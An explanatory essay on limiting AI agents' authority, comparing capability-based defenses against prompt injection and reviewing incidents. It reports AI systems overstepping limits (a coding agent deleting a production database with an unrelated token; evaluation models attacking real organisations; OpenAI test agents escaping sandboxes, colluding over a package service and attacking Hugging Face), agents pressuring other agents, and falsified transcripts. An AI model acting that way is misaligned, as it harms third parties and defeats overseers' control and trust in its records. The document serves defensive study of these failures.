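Three kinds of attack still succeeded with GPT-4o. Some sought only a misleading text reply, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others changed an argument that the policy did not protect. The rest changed a protected argument, using a value from a field that the policy had not labelled as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe the last two kinds as gaps in the policy. They froze each policy before testing, so the same gaps were presumably present in the tests with GPT-5.4. No attack succeeded with that model, probably because of how it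 responded to the attacks as well as what AgentCap blocked.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent on the same cases and found it less useful than AgentCap. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of requests without attacks and 59.64% under attack, compared with 78.35% and 74.88% for AgentCap. They say Progent's generated policies often blocked legitimate calls whose argument values the policies didn't cover.

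Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report a lower attack success rate for AgentCap than for Progent, which means that Progent let through more than 5.09% of attacks on GPT-4o in their test. Shi and colleagues had measured 1.0% for Progent. The difference may be partly because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao restored two attacker goals that Progent's released software leaves out. The comparison also favours AgentCap because its developers wrote its policies by hand for each application, while a language model had to generate Progent's for each request.

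### DelegateGuard and permitted destinations

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on delegation between agents. In its main example, an assistant summarises a confidential contract and asks a worker to format the summary. A malicious clause tells the worker to send the contract's restrictions to an outside web address.

DelegateGuard gives the worker a capability that specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times agents may delegate it. The worker can send the formatted summary only to the user. A delegating agent can narrow the data and the destinations, which it cannot do in AgentCap because the resource is fixed. Cancelling a capability also cancels every capability derived from it.

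In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. All nine of those leaks occurred in a code-review task, where the worker was allowed to post public comments and the attacker got it to include details of a secret vulnerability. The agents completed all 45 of the runs that were not attacked.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type can prevent such leaks, because a monitor that ignores a message's content and length must treat a harmless comment and one containing a secret the same way. The web server in Rajani and colleagues' SQL injection example had the same weakness. In a related test, a filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

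A plain list of permitted destinations did as well as DelegateGuard in some of the leak tests. DelegateGuard also blocked ten other actions that the list allowed, in which a worker either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. But DelegateGuard's protection depends heavily on the first grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to that grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

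### The Endo Familiar

The Endo Familiar comes more directly from the object-capability tradition. In an online discussion started by zmanian, Kris Kowal introduced himself as the project's technical lead and described it as a new way for users to manage the capabilities of bots and apps. The Familiar builds on Endo, a set of tools for Hardened JavaScript.

Kowal had earlier outlined an AI agent for Endo in *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, a plan on GitHub. The agent would start with a few powers, such as exchanging messages with the user and asking for further capabilities. It would even have to request access to the language model. When the model wrote code, the user would see a request to run it. An attacker who misled the model would have to get harmful code past the user, who might not understand the code.

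A commenter in the same discussion advised designers to assume that agents will share every capability they receive, and to make capabilities revocable from the start. Bishop's islands are based on the same assumption. Kowal's outline describes a design and includes no tests that would allow a comparison with CaMeL or AgentCap.

### Fixed attacks and hand-written policies

Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but fails against a new one. They intended their benchmark, AgentDojo, to grow as researchers designed attacks for each defence. In one of their experiments, choosing the best of four attack wordings for each case raised the attack success rate by about ten percentage points.

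Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao instead tested AgentCap with the benchmarks' existing attacks. An attacker who knew how AgentCap worked could look for unprotected arguments and unlabelled fields, which had already let some ordinary attacks through. Tran-Truong and colleagues did write 26 attacks against their own monitor, and three succeeded, all through the public code-review comments. However, developers may overlook the same weaknesses when writing attacks as they did when designing the defence.

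The developers also wrote the policies for AgentCap and DelegateGuard. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao based theirs on the benchmark's tool descriptions and user requests, which is fair because they did not use the attacks. But a company rarely has a complete list of what its staff will ask an agent to do, so its policies would probably block more legitimate work, allow more harmful calls, or both.

AgentCap's percentages come from a single run of each test, so they don't show how much the results would vary between runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues report confidence intervals. For a model with no successful attacks in 949 cases, the interval for the attack success rate extends to 0.4%. But the calculation treats the cases as independent, and they all combine the same 97 requests with only 35 attacker's goals. The interval also applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark.

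The 2024 version of AgentDojo reset the agent after each request. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that in longer use, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until the user assigned a task that required the tools the attack needed. AgentCap does not yet track the source of information once an agent stores it in long-term memory, so the agent could trust an attacker's text in a later session.

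## Who decides how much authority a task needs

Outside a benchmark, someone has to decide how much authority a task needs before anyone knows exactly what the task will involve. For desktop software, advocates of capabilities found a way to avoid this decision by giving a program access to a file when the user picks it.

### The powerbox in CapDesk and Polaris

The text editor that Karger described on the CAP computer needed the user's whole directory because people typed file names into it. A powerbox, a trusted process that can reach all the user's files, removes this need by displaying the file-selection window itself, instead of leaving that to the editor. When the user picks a file, the powerbox gives the editor access to that file and no other. Users would have picked the file anyway, so they have no extra security question to answer.

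CapDesk, an experimental desktop, worked this way, and researchers at Hewlett-Packard then adapted the idea for Windows XP. Their system, Polaris, left Windows and its applications unchanged and altered only how the applications started. When a user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris did the following:

1. It copied the spreadsheet to a folder that a restricted user account could reach.
2. It started a synchroniser, a program that kept the copy and the original the same.
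3. It started Excel under the restricted account, which could not open the user's other files.
4. If the user later clicked File Open, it replaced Excel's window with the powerbox's and made the chosen file available too.

Excel had no permission to change the original spreadsheet, but it had the authority to do so through the synchroniser. If the machine crashed, the synchroniser stopped and left no permissions to clean up. Adding the restricted account to the file's access list would have worked less well. Microsoft Word, for example, creates temporary files beside the document it is editing, so it would have needed write access to the whole folder.

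Trials of Polaris began in June 2005 with 15 people in Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, 10 elsewhere in the company and some outsiders. One executive used Polaris for several days before the researchers told him it was on his machine. Some users visited web pages that contained viruses, and the damage they reported stayed within the restricted account. These results show that people could work normally while their programs had much less authority. They are weaker evidence of security, because the trials were small, the developers ran them, and users may not notice a theft.

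The 2006 version of Polaris did not limit network access, so a virus could still send the open document to a competitor. Many games and the encryption program PGP would not run under it, and it did not work well with spreadsheets that referred to other spreadsheets.

### Buttons that grant access

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea to resources that a file-selection window cannot cover, such as a camera or a phone's location. It introduced "access control gadgets", which are buttons that the system controls and an app places in its own window. Clicking the camera button lets the app take a picture. The app cannot draw over the button or click it, and the button works only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so the app cannot move it under the user's finger just before a tap.

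To find out how many apps could work this way, Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps and found 143 uses of resources such as the camera, contacts and text messages. For 62% of these uses, the app needed access only in direct response to a user action. They concluded that 95 of the apps could run with least privilege if the system also provided a button for scheduled access and let apps embed displays from other apps. The other five had to respond to events such as incoming messages. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* likewise recommends a separate form of authorisation for background access.

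Roesner and colleagues also surveyed 139 users, more than 40% of whom wrongly believed that apps could read the clipboard only when the user pasted. In a second survey of 186 people, most thought that an app could not, and should not, use the camera or send a text message before they pressed the relevant button. They were less concerned about location. The design therefore matches what many people already assume, but the surveys measured expectations rather than behaviour, and most respondents were men. A malicious app could still trick people into pressing a real button, for instance by using location buttons as the circles in a game of tic-tac-toe.

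The usual alternative is to ask the user. Android used to list permissions at installation, while iOS displayed a prompt the first time an app tried to use a resource. Roesner and colleagues argue that users learn to ignore prompts because a prompt seems unnecessary when they have just requested the action. In a grant summary on Grantome, researchers reported from their earlier work that users often grant permissions because they do not understand them, are used to granting them, or feel they have no choice.

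### What people approve for a coding agent

Users of AI agents often describe a goal without choosing any files. Someone who asks an agent to fix a failing test may not know which files are involved, and the agent finds out as it works. Many products have therefore gone back to permission prompts.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To test how well users catch dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%)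 refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing a product meant to replace the prompts. But Anthropic's usage data also suggest that people tire of the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules approving some commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

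Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them for approval. They may have been judging the plans' quality rather than their safety, but people do seem to pay attention to decisions about the work itself, and the powerbox uses decisions of that kind.

A sandbox avoids many prompts by setting limits in advance. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one that restricts the files Claude Code's commands can use and the network addresses they can contact. The user gets a prompt only when a command tries to go outside those limits, which reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a sandboxed agent can still change a project folder it may write to and, if it has network access, send out any data it can read. Someone also has to adjust the sandbox whenever the agent needs access to something new.

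In August 2026, Anthropic made a classifier model the default reviewer for individual and team subscribers. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files and web pages the agent has read, so an attacker's text in them cannot influence it directly. In an earlier evaluation, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

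An outside company also tested prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models with the classifier on. But only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks off, so we can learn little from the test about what the classifier added.

### How MiniScope calculates permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, tried to calculate the permissions a task needs, so that neither a person nor a model would have to estimate them. They start from the methods that each OAuth scope allows, such as reading a calendar event. MiniScope works as follows:

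1. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make.
2. A solver chooses the scopes that allow all of these calls at the lowest total cost. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows.
3. If the user has not already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks whether to allow them once, for this session, always or not at all.
4. A checker outside the model compares each call with the granted scopes. It adds the user's credentials only if the call passes, so the agent never holds them.

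Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give the wrong answer, because several scopes may allow the same call. This is true of 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods. Suppose a plan has to read an event and read the user's settings, and a service offers three scopes:

| Scope | Methods it allows | Can read events | Can read settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | yes | no |
| B | 4 | no | yes |
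| C | 5 | yes | yes |

Taking the narrowest scope for each call gives A and B, with a total cost of 7. Scope C covers both calls at a cost of 5. For each scope v, let x(v) be 1 if the solver chooses it and 0 if not. The solver then minimises

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on condition that at least one chosen scope allows each call in the plan.

Zhu and colleagues applied the solver to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. Six requested more authority than their tools needed.

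| Connector | Methods allowed by the requested scopes | Methods allowed by MiniScope's choice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, offered only to read email but requested permission to change and delete it.

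They also asked five language models to choose scopes for simulated requests in ten real applications. Three commercial models from 2025 matched the solver's answer in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. When the commercial models were wrong, they mostly chose scopes that allowed too much. MiniScope made tasks take 1–6% longer. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

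A model's answer counted as wrong if it allowed more methods than the solver's, but this measure treats deleting a file the same as reading its title. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises a deeper difficulty. A task can have several minimal sets of permissions, none of which contains another. For example, an agent might be able to do a job with either read access to all of a user's email or full control of one folder. Someone then has to decide which permission would do more harm if misused.

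MiniScope also depends on the user's attention. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email and grants it read-only access. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope asks the user for permission to send and delete messages. The user refuses, and the task stops. But a user who approves prompts by habit would have allowed the deletion. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that once the user has allowed the agent to send email, MiniScope does not stop it from emailing an attacker. They measured permissions, delay and user effort, but not how many attacks MiniScope stops.

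### Policies written by people and by models

Mellafe Zuvic wants people to write an agent's policy because he considers it circular for a model to set its own limits. He would not let models draft the policy even in advance, and he would keep it fixed throughout a conversation. Zhu and colleagues object that writing such policies takes expertise and that rules written in advance often don't fit what users ask for. They also distrust policies written by models, since telling a model to follow least privilege does not guarantee that it will.

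People also grant too much authority. The six connectors in Zhu and colleagues' table are examples, and *SkillScope* (2026) found 6,590 over-privileged packages among 68,312 "skills", which are reusable sets of instructions and code for agents. People may do this for convenience as much as by mistake. The Frontier Model Forum notes that agents are less useful for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day, when permissions are granted for one task and revoked immediately afterwards.

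The best defense of hand-written policies is that they don't have to anticipate every task. A firm can take its list of verified bank accounts and its refund limit from its own records, and apply them to every request, whether it comes from a customer or appears in an email. The model can then choose freely among actions that can't do much harm. This approach works better for payments than for programming, where a harmful command can take countless forms.

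Supporters of model-written policies can reply that the danger depends on when the model writes the policy. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents in which a model predicts what authority a task needs before it has access to any project files or tool results. Ordinary software turns the prediction into a limit for the whole task, and any helper agents receive their authority from within that limit. An instruction hidden in a project file can't influence the prediction because the model makes it before it can read the file. However, the user may have pasted an attacker's text into the request. The prediction may also be too low, and any later request for more authority would still need approval from outside the model, as Progent's policy expansions do.

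A model could also write narrower rules than a person would have time to write. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that no OAuth scope can express the rule that a transfer must match the bill the user asked the agent to pay. It proposes deriving permission for each operation, including its arguments, from the user's request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that this derivation can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for more authority than the user intended.

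Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines the two approaches. Each role in a firm has a ceiling on its authority, a classifier selects what the current task needs, and fixed rules forbid dangerous combinations. If an attacker fools the classifier, the agent still cannot exceed the ceiling for its role. This limits the harm from a corrupted model without requiring a person to foresee each task, but someone still has to set the ceilings low enough.

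### A study that could decide

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege. It recommends measuring attacks stopped, actions wrongly refused, the burden on users, delay, compatibility with existing identity systems and the quality of audit records.

A decisive study would follow employees who used the same agent on their own accounts for several months. Staff would write and maintain the policy for one group. For the second group, a model would write the policy before reading any outside text and could not change it afterward. The third group would use the model's policy too, but staff would limit how much authority it could grant. Attackers who knew how each system worked would plant instructions in the material the agents read. Researchers would also need to record every time someone loosened a rule to get work done.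 Otherwise, a hand-written policy could appear to block little only because it had come to allow almost everything.

If the second group suffered no more successful attacks than the first, the objection that model-written policies are circular would matter little in practice. If staff kept refusals low without loosening the rules, there would be little reason to involve a model. Such a study needs real requests, which are hard to obtain. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write their requests because few real ones are public and using people's private requests raises privacy concerns.

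## What limits on authority can and cannot do with a capable agent

An agent can do harm without an attacker. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Crane, the company's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing routine work on a test version of the system when a mismatched credential stopped it. The agent decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, looked for a credential that would allow this, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

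PocketOS had created that credential, an access token, to add and remove web domains. Railway, the company that hosted the database, did not offer tokens restricted to one kind of operation, so this one could also delete data. A single request deleted the database and the backups in the same volume. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but no software outside the model enforced that rule.

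The cause was excess authority. The agent could read files that its task did not require, and the token allowed operations beyond its purpose. Under a capability design, the agent would have started with access to the test version only, and the token would have been a capability for changing domains. An agent that found the token anyway could have taken websites offline, but it could not have deleted the database. Crane wrote this account as an angry customer, but Abdelwahab's post for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, centres on the same request. The agent's written "confession" is weaker evidence, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong.

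### Why the agent's motive does not matter

A narrower token would have protected the database no matter what led the agent to delete it. Mellafe Zuvic makes this argument for ScopeGate, his program for checking tool calls. An attacker might inject text into a document. An attacker might also tamper with a model before a company downloads it, so that a secret phrase triggers a harmful action, and researchers cannot yet reliably find such a trigger in a model. But either attack ends in the same tool call, such as a payment to an unapproved account, and ScopeGate refuses it. The same reasoning applies to a model that pursues the wrong goal because of how its developer trained it.

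People can also inspect a limit before the agent starts, for example by reading the list of operations that a token permits. Nobody can list everything a language model will do by reading its weights. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that models fail in ways that are hard to predict, while fixed controls suit the environment they run in and can determine how far the damage spreads.

Limiting an agent's authority caps the harm it can do, though the cap may be higher than it looks. If an agent can refund up to £100 on each of 200 orders, the shop could lose £20,000. A limit on total refunds would protect the shop better than a limit on each refund.

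A limit on an agent's authority works the same way whatever the agent is trying to do, but only if the agent cannot get around the software that enforces it. A more capable agent is more likely to find a way around that software.

### A limit that existed only in the prompt

Inspection helps only if someone checks the system itself and not just a description of it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models had to find secret information on a simulated network. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that ran the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials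 and gained access to several hundred rows of real data.

The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warned that this was not a controlled comparison. If the network had been closed, none of the three could have attacked the organisations outside.

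In September, Anthropic raised the number of incidents to four, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic had said in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company has since revised that diagnosis, and that none of the prompts told the models which systems they could attack. How much blame the models share is therefore debatable, but the boundary was clearly at fault, because a misconfiguration had left the connection open every time.

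Under a capability design, the test programs would have had no network access unless someone gave them a capability for it, and a reviewer could have checked a list for that capability. The partner could still have granted the capability by mistake. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### Flaws in the software that enforces limits

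A capable agent may break a limit even when engineers think they have configured it correctly. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately, but they could install software from a shared package service. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

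All three kinds of failure contributed. The agents had excess authority because the minimal permission to install packages also let them send messages, which someone reading only the list of permissions would not have noticed. The agents also misused authority that OpenAI had granted. The package service had internet access so that it could download software, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents made it send other requests for them. This made the service a confused deputy. The boundary itself was also flawed, because the service contained previously unknown bugs that gave the agents wider control over it.

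A capability design could have given each agent a separate, read-only view of approved packages, which would have removed this way of sending messages. It could also have let the service contact only the sites that supply packages, so an agent that took over the service would have gained access only to those sites. But two agents also gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, so the package service was not the only weak layer. The agents also used credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online, and capabilities that are secret numbers can leak in the same way.

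OpenAI had already tried to fix the package service. On July 5 and 6, after the agents' activity crashed it, engineers removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the routes they knew about. The tests resumed on July 7, and by the end of July 8, agents were again exchanging messages and using the internet.

The number of agents made such discoveries more likely. Suppose each of N agents searches independently and has a chance p of finding a flaw. The chance that at least one succeeds is

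1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If 1,200 agents each have an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. One success could then help all the others, because the agents shared what they found.

Advocates of limits can reply that engineers should make the enforcing software small enough to verify and use more than one barrier. The seL4 microkernel comes closest to meeting the first requirement, but its proofs make assumptions about hardware and leave out timing channels, and a capable agent could look for weaknesses in both areas. OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work. If each layer fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. But if both layers depend on the same service, one flaw in it may defeat both.

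OpenAI still considers least privilege vital but says nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* notes that the company blamed the incident on alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend) as much as on security.

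Better alignment and tighter limits can reinforce each other. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in its public products. If p in the example fell a hundredfold, the chance of at least one success would drop from 70% to about 1.2%.

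Monitoring may also catch an agent that has got past a barrier. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But an alert helps only if someone acts on it. A security tool had raised an alert about the agents' activity on June 27, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop.

### Agents that need wide authority

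OpenAI had let its agents use the package service because many programming tasks require installing software. It describes the arrangement as a balance between security and usefulness. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges this trade-off, and its list of unsolved research problems includes permissions that change with each task.

However, agents often hold authority that their work does not require. A token that could change only domains would have met PocketOS's needs, and Railway could have offered one. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a "logged out" mode, in which an agent acts without the user's credentials. An agent that compares hotel prices could work this way until the user wants to book a room.

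If a task requires dangerous authority, a service can make the effects reversible. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours when they were deleted through its website, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has now applied the same delay to both, and that PocketOS got its data back. The delay would help even if the agent was authorized to delete the volume, but it would not undo the leak of a secret, and a bank may be unable to recall a payment.

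Some tasks need wide authority that includes the power to take irreversible actions. A company might want an agent to repair security flaws across its whole network, which could require control of almost every machine. A limit that let the agent do this job would also let it do enormous damage. The company would have to rely on the model to behave well, divide the job into smaller ones or give up some of the benefit.

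### Permitted actions that combine into harm

An agent can also cause harm through a series of individually acceptable actions. The Frontier Model Forum describes the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, look up private data and send it out. One proposed rule therefore bars any agent from having all three at once.

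Agents that communicate can defeat this rule. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot contact anyone outside the firm, while another can post on the firm's public website but cannot read the records. If the first agent sends the records to the second, the second can publish them.

| | Read customer records | Post on the public website |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | no |
| Agent 2 | no | yes |
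| Both, with a shared message board | yes | yes |

A reviewer who examines each agent separately will conclude that neither can leak the records. But if they share a message board, the first agent can copy the records there and the second can publish them. Tallam's rule for delegation takes the intersection of the agents' rights, because it asks what a task should allow. To find out what a group of communicating agents could do, a reviewer has to start from the union:

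combined rights = A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ

Even the union may be too small, since it leaves out what other programs will do at the agents' request.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in OpenAI's tests combined their efforts and reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

The reply is to treat agents that can communicate as a single subject, much as Bishop's islands group subjects that can share rights. This requires a complete list of the channels between the agents, and the people in charge have to know what is on it. By late June, some OpenAI staff knew that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the company says this was not apparent to the leaders responsible for handling the July 5 incident. Systems such as AgentCap can also refuse combinations of permissions,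 but only those that somebody thought to forbid.

### Persuading someone who has more authority

An agent with little authority may be able to influence someone with more. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that ScopeGate does not restrict the text a model returns to a user. If ScopeGate blocks a change to the shop's bank account, the model can still tell the owner that the change is urgent and ask the owner to make it.

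OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. One agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised. Another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Designs such as multi-CaMeL can keep one agent's untrusted text out of another's instructions, but they cannot shield a person in the same way, because a person has to read a message to judge it.

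An agent's authority includes what others will do at its request, so a careful review would count the owner's power over the bank account as partly the agent's. The shop could then require a second person to confirm the new account through a separate source before approving any change.

That works only if the second person checks. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts didn't check, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people click through can create an illusion of oversight. Limits on authority are weakest against persuasion, because someone in the business must be able to change the account when there is a good reason.

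### Tests that would show whether limits hold

Researchers could find out whether limits hold as agents improve by testing increasingly able models against one fixed boundary. They would tell the agents how the boundary works and reward them for getting past it. Before each run, they would write down the greatest harm that the granted authority allows. Harm beyond that amount would show that the boundary had failed, while misuse within it would show that the grant was too generous. If boundary failures became more common with each new model, the limit would offer only temporary protection.

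The tests should include tasks that agents cannot complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when they could spend longer reasoning. They would have much less reason to look for a way out of a short test with solvable tasks.

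Researchers would also need many runs. The six harmful runs that Anthropic found in July amount to about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 5,000 runs would include no harmful ones about 81% of the time. This estimate is rough because four of the six came from the same test and so were not independent. As a rule of thumb, if n independent runs produce no failures, researchers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent runs without a failure.

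The agents must not be able to alter the results, so software they cannot change would have to record what they did. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

One round of tests would soon be out of date because engineers keep changing the systems around an agent. OpenAI recommends using AI agents to continually test whether important limits still hold. Outsiders should run some of these tests, since a developer may overlook its own mistakes. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts, but they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

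Published incidents are also one-sided, because companies disclose escapes but rarely count the times a limit stopped one. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August on unsanctioned activity in its own tests. According to The Record, the institute named the models and gave the number and nature of the incidents, and a spokesperson said it had found no harm. Reports like this would be more useful if they also gave the number of attempts each limit blocked. Companies could then compare agents using ordinary credentials with agents given capabilities for each task, on the same work and with the same models.
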